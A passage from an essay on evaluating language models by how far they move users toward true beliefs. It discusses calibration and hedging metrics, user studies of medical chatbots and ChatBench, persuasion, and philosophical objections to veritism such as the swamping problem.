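| Second on the leaderboard | 46.5% | 20 | 67% |
| First on the leaderboard | 54.8% | 39 | 94% |

The leader's calibration error is less than half of GPT-4o's, but this doesn't show that it is better at judging its own answers. We would see the same figures if both models claimed to be more than 90% sure of everything and the leader was right more often. The second-place model can't have averaged more than about 67% confidence, so it must have expressed much more doubt than a model that is always 90% sure. Its accuracy is almost the same as Gemini's, but its calibration error is less than half as large.

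HLE probably exaggerates models' overconfidence, at least for older models, because its makers rejected questions that leading models could answer. Suppose a model is 80% sure of each of 1,000 answers and gets 800 right, so it is perfectly calibrated. If a benchmark keeps only the 200 questions the model missed, the model will have an accuracy of 0% and a calibration error of 80 percentage points.

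Overconfidence also shows up on other tests. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, people predicted that they would get about 18.0 questions right and got 15.5, while ChatGPT predicted 22.7 and got 16.3. After the test, people lowered their estimate to 16.7, but ChatGPT raised its estimate to 22.9. ActuIA reports on a 2026 preprint that found three OpenAI systems most overconfident on the hardest tasks, where users most need a warning.

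Kalai and colleagues point out that calibration error doesn't measure hallucination. A model that always gives wrong answers with 0% confidence has a calibration error of 0, while one that always gives right answers with 0% confidence has an error of 100%, although it never hallucinates. Yet the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* lists miscalibration on HLE as one of six tests in an index of risky behaviour. A model that always gives 90% confidence could improve its result on that test just by getting better at mathematics.

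The Brier score alone has a similar problem if it rates only a model's confidence in its own answer, since a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence has no loss. A simple repair is to subtract the Brier loss from accuracy. An answer with confidence x then earns 1 − (1 − x)² if it is right and −x² if it is wrong. Both of Kalai and colleagues' extreme models score 0, and a model that is always right and certain scores 1. If an answer has probability p of being right, the best confidence to state is p, which gives an expected score of p². The model therefore does best by choosing its most probable answer and reporting its confidence accurately. (The calculations are this reference's own.)

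### Calibrated but uninformative

A model can be perfectly calibrated without helping users decide which of its answers to trust. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the example of a model that is right 60% of the time and states 60% confidence in every answer. The table compares it with a second model, invented for this reference, that is 90% sure of half its answers and 30% sure of the rest. Each model answers 100 questions.

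| | Always 60% sure | 90% or 30% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60 | 45 + 15 = 60 |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 |
| Brier loss | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Accuracy minus Brier loss | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Answers above a 75% threshold | none | 50, of which 45 are right |

The two models have the same accuracy and calibration error, but users can tell from the second model's confidence which half of its answers to check. Yona and colleagues call this ability discrimination. The Brier score rewards discrimination as well as calibration.

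A similar difference appears in *Prompt-dependent performance of multimodal AI model in oral diagnosis*. With its best prompt, the AI had an expected calibration error of 0.247, almost the same as the 0.252 for a consensus of human experts. But its Brier loss was 0.238, compared with 0.152 for the experts. The experts must have been right more often, or their confidence must have better distinguished right diagnoses from wrong ones, or both, which calibration error alone would not have shown.

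Researchers often measure discrimination by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Yona and colleagues find that published results for realistic factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model that was wrong 25% of the time and had an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its error rate to 5% by abstaining, the model had to discard 52% of its right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 it still had to discard about 28%, and the loss became negligible only at 0.95 or above.

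Yona and colleagues conjecture that models may never separate truths from errors perfectly. The AUROC figures they cite come partly from models as old as GPT-4, so they are weak evidence about newer models. But newer models don't necessarily do well. In *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions*, ChatGPT-5 had the best accuracy, about 79% after a correction for guessing, but the correlation between its stated confidence and its correctness was −0.09, statistically indistinguishable from zero, so its confidence would not have helped a doctor decide which answers to check.

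### Confidence in words

Chatbots usually express doubt in words rather than percentages, so a grader has to decide how confident "probably" or "I might be mistaken" sounds. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) converts hedges to probabilities using psycholinguistic studies that matched them to ranges. A language model then picks out each claim in a reply and rates how decisive it sounds.

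*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) also uses models to convert hedges into numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 listed hedges ranging from complete ignorance to certainty, and three small language models rated how confident sentences containing them sounded, from 0 to 100, ignoring whether the content was true. This is cheap and can cover many more phrases than a study of human readers could, but the sentences may sound more or less confident to people than they do to models.

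Once researchers assign a number to a hedge, they can compare it with the model's internal confidence, which they estimate from how often the model repeats its answer. Yona and colleagues call a close match faithful uncertainty. If "probably" counts as 0.7 and the model gives 1912 in 95% of its attempts, "probably 1912" understates the model's confidence by 0.25.

The usual summary score, called cMFG, groups answers by internal confidence, averages how closely the hedges match that confidence within each group, and then averages the group scores with equal weight. A score of 1 means the hedges match internal confidence perfectly, 0.5 means they are unrelated to it, and 0 means they run opposite to it. A model that never hedges scores about 0.5, because it matches well when it is confident and badly when it isn't. Without the grouping, a model that was nearly always confident could score very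 well by never hedging. Yona and colleagues report that the leading models of 2024 matched their hedges to their internal confidence poorly, usually sounding confident even when that confidence was low.

Misstated confidence should be easier to fix than factual errors, because a model needs access only to its own confidence, not to the facts. But training can teach the wrong behavior. If an example trains a model to answer "I'm not sure" when its confidence is high, the model learns to understate its confidence. A model could also learn to hedge whenever a question mentions someone obscure, which would look like self-knowledge but wouldn't be based on its confidence. The later stages of training also often make models more overconfident.

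Faithfulness differs from calibration, and neither guarantees truth. A model that gives the same false date every time, without a hedge, is perfectly faithful. Yona and colleagues call this an honest mistake and accept that only more knowledge can prevent it. They also propose counting only confident errors as hallucinations, so that a suitably hedged error becomes a hypothesis for the user to consider. A veritist can agree that the hedge reduces the harm but should still count the error. If a reader comes to believe a false answer to degree 0.6, the Brier loss is 0.36, which is much less than the loss of 1 for certainty but still more than 0.

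There is, however, a good case for hedging instead of abstaining. Suppose a model is right about 60% of a group of answers and can't tell which. With a threshold of 75%, it would withhold them all and score 0. If it instead gives each answer with a stated confidence of 60%, it scores 0.36 per question on accuracy minus Brier loss. Users benefit only if they take the hedge to mean about 60%.

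## What users come to believe

Whether a reader takes "probably 1912" to mean 60% depends on the reader, so no test of the model alone can settle it. Nor can such a test show whether the reader believed the answer, already knew it, or had forgotten it by the next morning. Goldman gives a source credit for changing people's beliefs, and a benchmark stops at the answer. Several things happen in between:

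1. Someone puts a question to the model in their own words, perhaps leaving out something important.
2. They already have some belief about the answer, which may be right or wrong.
3. They accept what the model tells them, reject it, or move part of the way towards it. This is uptake.
4. They may check the answer somewhere else.
5. They remember it, forget it, or remember it wrongly.

Benchmark makers write the whole question themselves and measure nothing else on the list. They may also test a slightly different system from the one people use, since they usually reach a model through a programming interface rather than a chatbot. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) is about this difference.

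### How prior beliefs and uptake change a model's value

Suppose a group of people ask a model about things they mostly know, and they would be right 95% of the time without help. If the model is right 97% of the time and they adopt every answer, their accuracy rises by 2 percentage points. If they adopt only some of its answers at random, it rises by less. They could gain more than 2 points only if they could tell when the model was right and they were wrong.

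Suppose one group of users asks about a familiar subject, where they would be right 95% of the time on their own. A model that is right 97% of the time adds 2 points. Another group asks about something unfamiliar, where they would be right 10% of the time, and a model that is right 60% of the time adds 50 points. The less accurate model improves its users' accuracy 25 times as much because they had more to learn. They would still be better off with a more accurate model, but the scores of 97% and 60% don't measure how much either group gains.

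Using a language model can make people's conclusions much more accurate. In the randomized trial *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 medical students diagnosed written cases with or without a model. Students with a model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. For one rare disease of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with a model got the diagnosis right, and none of those without one did.

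Uptake matters as much as prior belief. Suppose people start with a degree of belief of 0.5 on some yes-or-no questions, and a model is right about 70% of them. If people become certain of the answers they accept and stay at 0.5 on the rest, then:

mean V-value = 0.5 + ½ × (u × c − w × i)

Here c and i are the shares of answers that are right and wrong, u is the share of right answers that people accept, and w is the share of wrong answers that they accept. If people accept every answer, the expression equals the net score in Goldman's units.

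| Model accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Mean V-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 80% | 80% | 0.66 |
| 70% | 80% | 40% | 0.72 |
| 77.5% | 80% | 80% | 0.72 |

People who accept 80% of all answers end up at 0.66. If they get better at spotting mistakes and accept only 40% of the wrong answers, they reach 0.72. Without that change in users, the developer would have to raise the model's accuracy by 7.5 percentage points to get the same result. Helping people notice errors can therefore do as much good as a sizeable improvement in the model, but accuracy scores don't measure this benefit.

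### Medical advice for the public

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured how much information is lost between a model and its users. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student getting a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the best action in each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

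In late 2024, 1,298 adults in the UK imagined themselves in one or two of these scenarios. They chose what to do and listed the conditions they had in mind. Three groups used a chatbot running GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

When Bean and colleagues gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the best course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% and less than 44.2% of the time, respectively. The control group, who relied on whatever they would otherwise have used, did about as well as the chatbot users at choosing what to do and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

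The table traces the relevant conditions from the model to the user. Its last column gives the 95% confidence interval for the average number of relevant conditions people listed.

| Group | Model alone names one | Model mentions one in conversation | Relevant conditions in the user's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 0.42–0.54 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 0.39–0.50 |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 0.34–0.43 |
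| Control | n/a | n/a | 0.55–0.67 |

The models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 69% of conversations, so about 26 percentage points were lost before users had a relevant suggestion to believe. Part of the reason is that users left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 of them the user's first message gave only some of the necessary information. Users added more symptoms later in seven of those 16.

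The models were also sensitive to small differences in wording. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar messages. One was told to lie down in a dark room, and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

The score fell by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the user's final list. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of those were relevant. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions, and 38.7% of those were relevant, which is only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random.

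The experiment has limits as a measure of belief. No participant was ill, and someone with a real headache might describe it more carefully than someone paid £2.25 to imagine one. A participant might also think of meningitis without writing it down. But the same limits applied to the control group, which did better.

All three models are old now. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to do better on medical benchmarks, but think it's unclear whether people using them will too. The medical students in the rheumatology trial did benefit, perhaps because they knew which symptoms to mention. But *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review, describes a trial in which access to a model didn't significantly improve the diagnostic reasoning of 50 physicians, even though the model did well by itself. The review argues that researchers should evaluate the person and the model as a team.

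Phrasing still affected the advice of ChatGPT Health, a health chatbot that OpenAI launched in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested it on 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 versions, for a total of 960 responses. The chatbot recommended care that wasn't urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies. This was more likely when the user played down the symptoms or mentioned friends or family who did, according to TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy*. No patients took part, so the test shows how wording changes the advice but not what people would do with it.

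### Turning a benchmark into conversations

Medical scenarios are unusually hard to describe to a chatbot. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) instead used 396 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgments from MMLU, a widely used benchmark. They asked GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8b, a much smaller model, each question 50 times, then recruited 650 people to answer the same questions by chatting with one of the two models.

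GPT-4o was 25 points more accurate than Llama when the models answered alone. When people used the models to answer, the gap shrank to 9 points, or to 5 if they tried each question themselves before chatting. A company choosing between a large model and a small one that runs on a phone might decide differently if it saw the smaller gap.

The gap between GPT-4o and Llama narrowed when people used them. GPT-4o's users were less accurate than the model alone on 57% of questions and more accurate on 15%. Llama's users were less accurate than the model alone on 39% and more accurate on 44%, partly because they caught some of its mistakes.

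Chang and colleagues looked at more than 300 conversations in which the user got a question wrong even though GPT-4o had answered it correctly all 50 times when asked directly. GPT-4o gave the user the right answer in only 36% of these conversations, so most of these users did not go wrong by ignoring a good answer. It gave no clear answer in 43% and a wrong one in 21%. Users had usually asked something a little different from the original question, often leaving out a detail that a mathematics problem needed.

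Only 34% of the conversations went the way a benchmark assumes, with the user typing something very close to the question, the model answering, and the user submitting that answer. The models' accuracy on a question also poorly predicted their users' accuracy on it. The correlation was about 0.45, but would have been around 0.9 if users had simply adopted the model's answers.

Even so, people did much better with a model than without one. Those who tried each question before chatting with the model went on to correct 54% of their wrong answers and change 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. If those rates held everywhere, using a chatbot would correct more answers than it spoiled unless users were already right more than about 84% of the time. We calculated this threshold ourselves, and the rates surely vary with the difficulty of the questions. The result fits the first worked example,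 in which people who already know most of the answers have little to gain.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

A reader who could tell good answers from bad ones could safely use a fairly unreliable model. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well people can tell the difference. They showed 301 people answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a small version of GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They chose questions across the whole range of the models' confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time.

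People generally overestimated the models' accuracy. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of about 0.59 or 0.60, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78 on the same measure, so it contained useful information about reliability that didn't reach the reader.

Longer explanations made people more confident without making them any better at spotting errors. A developer who improves a benchmark score by having a model explain itself at length will therefore also make the model's remaining mistakes more convincing.

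On the multiple-choice questions, people then gave their own answers and chose the model's 82% of the time. With GPT-3.5, they were right 51% of the time and the model 52%. When they overruled a model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. In the terms of the second worked example, they accepted most of the right answers and nearly as many of the wrong ones.

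Steyvers and colleagues also had the models write versions of their explanations that sounded unsure, somewhat sure or sure. In the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were closer to the truth, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Their own choices didn't improve, presumably because they had no better answer to choose. The benefit would show up in the Brier score, but not in a test that counted only their final answers.

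### Hedging and checking

People respond to hedges. In an experiment reported in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), participants relied on an answer 4% of the time if it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 92% of the time if it began "I'm completely sure it's". Some of the differences in between are hard to predict. The rate was 68% for "I'm fairly sure" and 52% for "I'm pretty sure", so a developer who treats the two phrases as equivalent will mislead some users.

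Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, looked at how hedges in AI answers affect the accuracy of people's own answers. Their 404 participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine, using any resources they liked. Most also saw answers attributed to an "AI system", which came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in 2023. Kim and colleagues picked four questions that Copilot had got right and four it had got wrong. For some participants, half of the answers began with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but it seems".

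The last two columns of the table are this report's own estimates. They can be calculated from the first two because exactly half of the AI's answers were right, but they are rough because the published percentages come from a statistical model rather than a simple count.

| What people saw | Agreed with the AI | Were right | Matched its right answers | Matched its wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
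| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | about 83% | about 34% |
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | about 95% | about 67% |
| AI with "I'm not sure, but" | 74.8% | 72.8% | about 98% | about 52% |

Without hedges, the AI made people less accurate than those who had no AI. That reflects the choice of questions, since a source that is wrong half the time on yes-or-no questions is no better than guessing. The more important result is that hedges brought people's accuracy nearly back to the level of those without AI. The hedges reduced belief in the wrong answers, apparently without changing belief in the right ones. The same change raised accuracy by 7.5 points in the worked example.

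It is odd that this worked, because Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, and a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. The most likely explanation is that hedges made people check. Participants reported doing their own web search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the unhedged ones. They were about equally accurate on both kinds, so seeing some hedges may also have made them more careful in general.

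"It's not clear, but" had weaker effects than "I'm not sure, but", and they weren't statistically significant. People who saw "I'm not sure" were also less keen to use the system again. A company that wants returning customers has a reason to leave the hedges out, even if its users would be right more often with them.

Most people checked little on their own unless something prompted them. Of those without the AI, 93% searched the web, compared with 19% of those given unhedged AI answers. The AI's answers came with links, and many people who had clicked on none of them said they had relied on their own reading of the sources. One said they assumed the answer was right if a link's title agreed with the AI. Clark and colleagues cite a study in which even random citations raised people's trust. Benchmarks that reward a model for giving sources may therefore overestimate how well sources protect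 users.

### Persuasion

Experiments on persuasion test how far a chatbot can move a belief, usually by asking people how strongly they hold a view before and after a conversation. Marchal and colleagues cite Costello and colleagues (2024) and Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) among the evidence that models are starting to affect political beliefs. Costello and colleagues had people talk with a model about a conspiracy theory they believed, and found that their belief weakened and stayed weaker. Hackenburg and colleagues compared ways of making models more persuasive on political issues, and found that the more persuasive models tended to make less accurate claims.

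On Goldman's measure, these results have opposite implications. If someone's belief in a false conspiracy theory falls from 0.8 to 0.6, their V-value on that question rises from 0.2 to 0.4. A misconception benchmark like TruthfulQA can't measure this gain, because it tests whether a model avoids the misconception, not whether it can talk anyone out of it. But persuasiveness does harm when the model is wrong. In the formula above, making a model more persuasive raises both u and w, which helps people if the model is right more often than wrong and hurts them otherwise. If making it more persuasive also makes it less accurate, people could hear more false claims and be more likely to believe them.

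### Memory

Bean, Chang, Steyvers, Kim and their colleagues all collected people's answers within a single session, so their results don't show how much people later forget. A belief that lasts an hour may be worth less than one that lasts for years, and a veritist needs some way to compare them.

Fallis illustrates the problem with amounts of knowledge at three successive times. Someone has 0, 3 and 3 in one outcome, and 0, 0 and 5 in the other. The first has the higher total, 6 to 5, but someone who cares mainly about how much people know at the end would prefer the second. Fallis also considers giving knowledge more weight when someone needs it, or discounting later knowledge as economists discount future money, though he doubts that a discount is justified.

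A chatbot that gives a quick answer is more likely to leave the user with a true belief that soon fades, while one that takes a student through a proof is more likely to produce lasting knowledge. The quick answer is better for someone who wants a train time, and it doesn't matter if they forget it by the weekend. A student with an exam in June needs to remember the material until then, so a single test right after the conversation would suit the traveller but not the student.

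### One source for millions of people

Goldman averages over everyone who uses a source, and it isn't obvious that averages capture what happens when millions of people use the same one. Suppose a million people want to know whether they can drink alcohol with a certain antibiotic. They could consult ten different sources, 100,000 people to each, or they could all ask one model. Every source is right 90% of the time, and the ten make their mistakes independently. (The example is this reference's own.)

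With either one model or ten sources, the expected number of true beliefs is 900,000. But with one model there is a 10% chance that all million people are wrong, while the chance that all ten sources are wrong is one in ten billion. If people believe what they are told and never discuss it, Goldman's measure gives no reason to prefer one arrangement to the other.

People discuss the answers they get, which gives a veritist a reason to prefer ten sources to a single model. Someone who hears the wrong answer from one source will probably meet someone who heard the right answer from another, and they may look into the disagreement. Friends who have all asked the same model will agree with each other, and their agreement will look like confirmation.

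Two things make this less worrying. A developer who finds the error can correct it for everyone at once, which nobody can do with ten printed encyclopedias. The same model also doesn't always give the same answer, as happened with the two people with the brain bleed. That inconsistency was dangerous for one of them, but if they had compared answers, they would have known that something was wrong.

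Averages also hide who benefits. Fallis compares two ways that knowledge could be spread among three people:

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Uneven spread | 3 | 10 | 3 | 5.3 | 3 |

Goldman's method, averaging, favours the uneven spread. A rule modelled on John Rawls's theory of justice favours the even spread, because it gives priority to those who have least. A third rule gives priority to those who need to know, so it favours the uneven spread if person 2 is the ship's navigator, but probably not if person 2 is a passenger.

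Fallis points out that averaging is the only one of these with a purely epistemic defence, which is that more knowledge is better than less. Defences of the others appeal to fairness or practical needs. He isn't sure that this rules them out, and for chatbots I don't think it does. Clark and colleagues note that getting good answers from a model takes some skill at asking. A model whose answers depend on this skill will spread knowledge unevenly, and people who already know a lot will learn the most. A health service could reasonably reject such a model even if it raised the average.

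Counting the distinct facts a group knows, rather than how many people know each one, can reverse even a comparison that looks obvious. In a third outcome, the three people know 5, 10 and 5 facts. Person 2 knows more than in the even spread, and the other two know just as many. But if persons 1 and 3 know only facts that person 2 also knows, the group knows 10 distinct facts, compared with 15 in an even spread where no two people know the same fact. Fallis concludes that it may be too simple to call an outcome better whenever nobody knows less and somebody knows more.

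A chatbot that gives everyone the same standard answer tends to leave a community's members knowing the same things. This suits patients who all need the same fact, but a hundred historians looking for something new to study would gain little from all learning the same ten facts.

### Measuring beliefs directly

Goldman's definition requires measuring people's degrees of belief before and after they use a source. *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026) collects something close to this. People with medical training answer questions from the US medical licensing exam and say how confident they are. They then read an analysis from a model, such as GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Haiku 4.5, and can highlight the parts that influenced them. These data could show whether someone changed their mind and which sentences led them to.

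A much larger trial, Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, enrolled 6,360 people and finished in July 2025. According to Veeva's listing, it assigned people to use either DeepSeek or a search engine and compared their diagnoses with their own first guesses. The trial therefore accounts for both what people already believed and what they would have used instead of a language model.

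Asking people for a first guess may change what they do next. Chang and colleagues worried that most people go straight to the chatbot in real life, so they ran their experiment with and without the first guess. The gap between the two models was smaller when people guessed first, so asking for a guess does seem to affect the results.

The cost is considerable. Chang and colleagues collected about nine conversations for each question and model, and paid people $5 for a session with nine conversations. At that rate, doing the same with SimpleQA's 4,326 questions would take about 40,000 conversations and $22,000 in basic pay for each model. For the 36 models on the first AA-Omniscience leaderboard, that would come to about $800,000. (These figures are this reference's own, and a sample of the questions would be enough for an overall score.)

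Time may be a bigger obstacle than money. Bean and colleagues finished collecting data in October 2024 and published in 2026. By then, developers had replaced the models used in the study. A laboratory could run a similar experiment faster on its own models, but would have to repeat it for every release.

Tests in real life need even more people. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) randomly gave some patients a chatbot before they saw a doctor, in an experiment with 179 physicians and more than 17,000 visits. Some physicians saw no patients with chatbot access, so the researchers can check whether seeing such patients changes how a doctor treats everyone else. The main outcomes are ones hospitals already record, such as prescriptions, but nobody routinely records what patients believe after a visit.

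Some of the most informative experiments would be unethical. Researchers can't give false medical advice to people who are ill to see how many believe it. Bean and colleagues used invented scenarios for this reason, and suggest moving towards more realistic conditions only once models do well in those scenarios. Kim and colleagues showed people wrong answers, but told them afterwards that some of what they had read might be inaccurate. Chang and colleagues add that participants need fair pay, informed consent and protection for anything personal they tell the chatbot.

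Safeguards in an experiment can also change its result. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), participants read on the screen that no professional had reviewed the tool's output and that it wasn't medical advice. They should clearly be told this, but the warning may make them believe less of what follows than they would at home, so the experiment could underestimate uptake.

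Simulated users would avoid most of these problems if they behaved like real ones, but those in Bean and colleagues' study did not. Language models playing the patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. Across individual scenarios, their results were unrelated to real people's results on naming conditions and only weakly related on choosing what to do.

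Chang and colleagues did better by training a simulator on their real conversations. On new questions, its accuracy correlated with that of real users at 0.63 for GPT-4o and 0.65 for Llama. The models' own accuracy when asked the questions directly correlated at 0.49 and 0.61. The simulator therefore clearly improved the correlation for GPT-4o but barely did for Llama, and training it required paying for thousands of real conversations.

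### Answer-only tests as a first stage

Ordinary benchmarks are still useful. A developer with fifty versions of a model can't recruit a thousand people to test each one, and answer-only tests are a cheap way to discard the bad ones. GPT-4o's users did better than Llama's on average, so a large difference between models carried over to their users, though much reduced.

Some simple changes also bring these tests closer to real use. Many versions of MMLU require a model to reply with a single letter, and when those scores were used to predict how users would do, they were off by an average of 21 points. When Chang and colleagues let the models answer freely, as a chatbot would, the average error fell to 10 points. Benchmark makers could go further without recruiting anyone, for example by leaving a detail out of the question and checking whether the model asks for it.

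The second stage requires testing with real users, which Bean and colleagues recommend before anyone deploys a model in healthcare. A developer could reserve this stage for the few models that pass the first. The developer could use a few hundred questions that people really ask, record what participants believe before and after using the model, and include a comparison group who use a search engine instead.

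How strict the first stage should be depends on how much models differ in ways it can't measure. A developer who kept only the most accurate model might discard one whose users spot more of its mistakes and end up with more true beliefs. Bean and colleagues' results give a reason for caution. Command R+ did worst of the three models when tested alone but mentioned a relevant condition most often in conversations with people, yet its users listed the fewest relevant conditions. The differences between the models in conversation were small enough to be due to chance. Still, a developer who had picked Llama 3 for scoring 99.2% when tested alone would have had users who did worse than people with a search engine.

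## Objections to counting only true belief

Some philosophers would object that a benchmark measured the wrong thing even if it measured exactly how far each model moves its users towards the truth. They think people should want more from a source than true beliefs, such as good reasons, understanding, honesty, or the chance to work things out for themselves. A veritist can reply that these goods matter because they lead to more true beliefs, in which case a good enough measure of V-value already covers them. Or the veritist can grant that these goods have value of their own but deny that this value is epistemic, just as a true belief may be comforting without being any better as a belief.

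### Lucky true beliefs

Two people ask chatbots when the last train leaves. The first person's chatbot looks up the timetable and gives the right time. The second person's chatbot makes up a time that happens to be right. Both people believe the answer and catch the train, so their beliefs have the same V-value. Yet most of us would say only the first person knew when the train left.

Both travellers knew in Goldman's weak sense of "know". *Reliabilism and the Value of Knowledge* (Goldman and Olsson, 2009) defends this sense with an example: if we ask how many people in a room know that Vienna is the capital of Austria, we count everyone who has the information, wherever they got it. Only the first traveller knew in Goldman's stronger sense, which also requires that a reliable process produced the belief. Philosophers call this theory reliabilism.

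Veritists have trouble explaining why this stronger kind of knowledge is worth more. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski compares beliefs with cups of coffee. People value a reliable espresso machine because it makes good espresso, but a good cup is no better for having come from a reliable machine. Likewise, if reliability matters only as a means to truth, it adds nothing to a belief that is already true. Philosophers call this the swamping problem, because the value of truth swamps the value of reliability.

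Pritchard (2016), in *Veritism and Epistemic Value*, argues that the real target is veritism, since the same reasoning applies to justification or anything else that matters only as a means to truth. He sets out the argument like this:

1. If a property is valuable only as a means to some good, it adds no value to something that already has that good.
2. Epistemic properties, such as reliability and justification, are valuable only as means to true belief.
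3. So knowledge is no more valuable than mere true belief.

Goldman and Olsson offer two replies, and each author has his own favourite. Olsson's looks to the future. Someone driving to Larissa, a city in Greece, comes to two forks in the road and relies on a navigation system, which gives the right direction at the first fork. If the system is reliable, it will probably be right at the second fork too. If it was right by luck, the driver may well get lost. A true belief from a reliable source therefore makes further true beliefs more likely, provided that four things hold:

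- The same kind of problem comes up again.
- The person still has access to the same method.
- They use it again because it worked before.
- A method that is reliable in one case is reliable in similar cases.

Chatbots don't always meet these conditions. A company can replace a model between questions, and a model that is excellent on law may be poor on health.

Kvanvig (2010), in *The Swamping Problem Redux*, objects that this reply depends on regularities that might not hold, and not on the nature of knowledge itself. Goldman and Olsson had already answered that everyday claims about value allow exceptions. For example, money is good to have even though people sometimes get killed for it. Pritchard's stronger objection is that the prospect of more good coffee is a reason to value the machine but doesn't make this cup any better.

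Goldman prefers a psychological reply. People value good motives because they tend to lead to good actions, and eventually come to value them for their own sake, even when a particular motive leads to no good action. Perhaps reliable ways of forming beliefs have acquired value in the same way. Pritchard compares this to a miser who has come to value money for its own sake, and who is mistaken to value it that way even though he does.

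Goldberg gives another reply in *A novel Process Reliabilist response to the Swamping Problem*, appealing to modal properties of reliably formed beliefs, which concern what is possible as well as what is actual.

Pritchard himself thinks a veritist can accept the argument if its conclusion is worded correctly. The second premise is about epistemic value, so it follows only that knowledge is no better *epistemically* than true belief. Knowledge may still be better overall, for instance because it is more useful. Goldman was not persuaded, but this seems the best of the replies, and it has a long history. Plato raised the puzzle in the *Meno*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge*, his answer was that knowledge is harder to lose. Someone who knows the way to Larissa will keep going when the road seems to head in the wrong direction, while someone with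 a mere true belief may turn back. A veritist can count that as a gain in true belief over time. Researchers could measure this gain by questioning a chatbot's users again after someone has contradicted what the chatbot told them.

The swamping problem is a minor objection to factuality benchmarks, because a benchmark evaluates a model rather than a single answer. A model that makes up train times will get a few right, but it won't keep guessing correctly over thousands of questions. A high score is therefore evidence of reliability, at least on questions like those in the test, and reliability is most of what Goldman's stronger kind of knowledge requires. Users are in a different position, like the two travellers, who had no way to tell which answer came from a timetable.

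### Citations as reasons

*In Defence of Veritism* (Pritchard, 2021) explains why a veritist can say that a link to the timetable would have helped. Someone with good reasons for a true belief also has other true beliefs that support it. Reasons also let people check whether the belief is true. A chef tastes a dish because she wants it to be delicious, not because tasting is her real goal. In the same way, people want to confirm an answer because they want the truth.

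Marchal and colleagues list several tests of how well models use sources, including ALCE, CiteEval and RAGAS. These measure whether the retrieved text supports a model's claims and whether the model's citations are correct. Like other tests of support, they don't measure whether the source is right.

Marchal and colleagues want models not only to cite sources but also to explain, on request, how they reached a conclusion, which tools they used, how they vetted the evidence and weighed conflicts in it, and what would show that they were wrong. The explanation must also reflect how the model actually reached its answer, and they note that a model's written reasoning can be a plausible account produced after the answer was settled. They expect such tests to matter more if AI systems come to know more than people in some fields. Evaluators would then lack a trustworthy answer key and would have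 to judge whether the reasoning is consistent and its claims are testable. In those fields, a veritist would need to use tests of justification in place of tests of truth.

Citations give readers a reason to believe a claim only if readers look at them. Since people often trust links they haven't opened, a model with excellent citations could still have users whose beliefs are no better founded than the lucky traveller's.

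### Understanding

A student can memorize the fact that the Moon's gravity is the main cause of the tides without understanding tides. Understanding a subject requires grasping how its parts fit together, and some philosophers think the goal of inquiry is understanding. In *Veritism and the Goal of Inquiry*, Pritchard responds to Catherine Elgin, the most radical of these philosophers.

Elgin argues that anyone who just wants true beliefs can get them easily. Repeatedly adding two to a number yields another truth with each sum, and so does joining "cats don't grow on trees" to any other statement with "or". A carefully controlled experiment produces far fewer truths, at much greater risk of error, yet it is more valuable.

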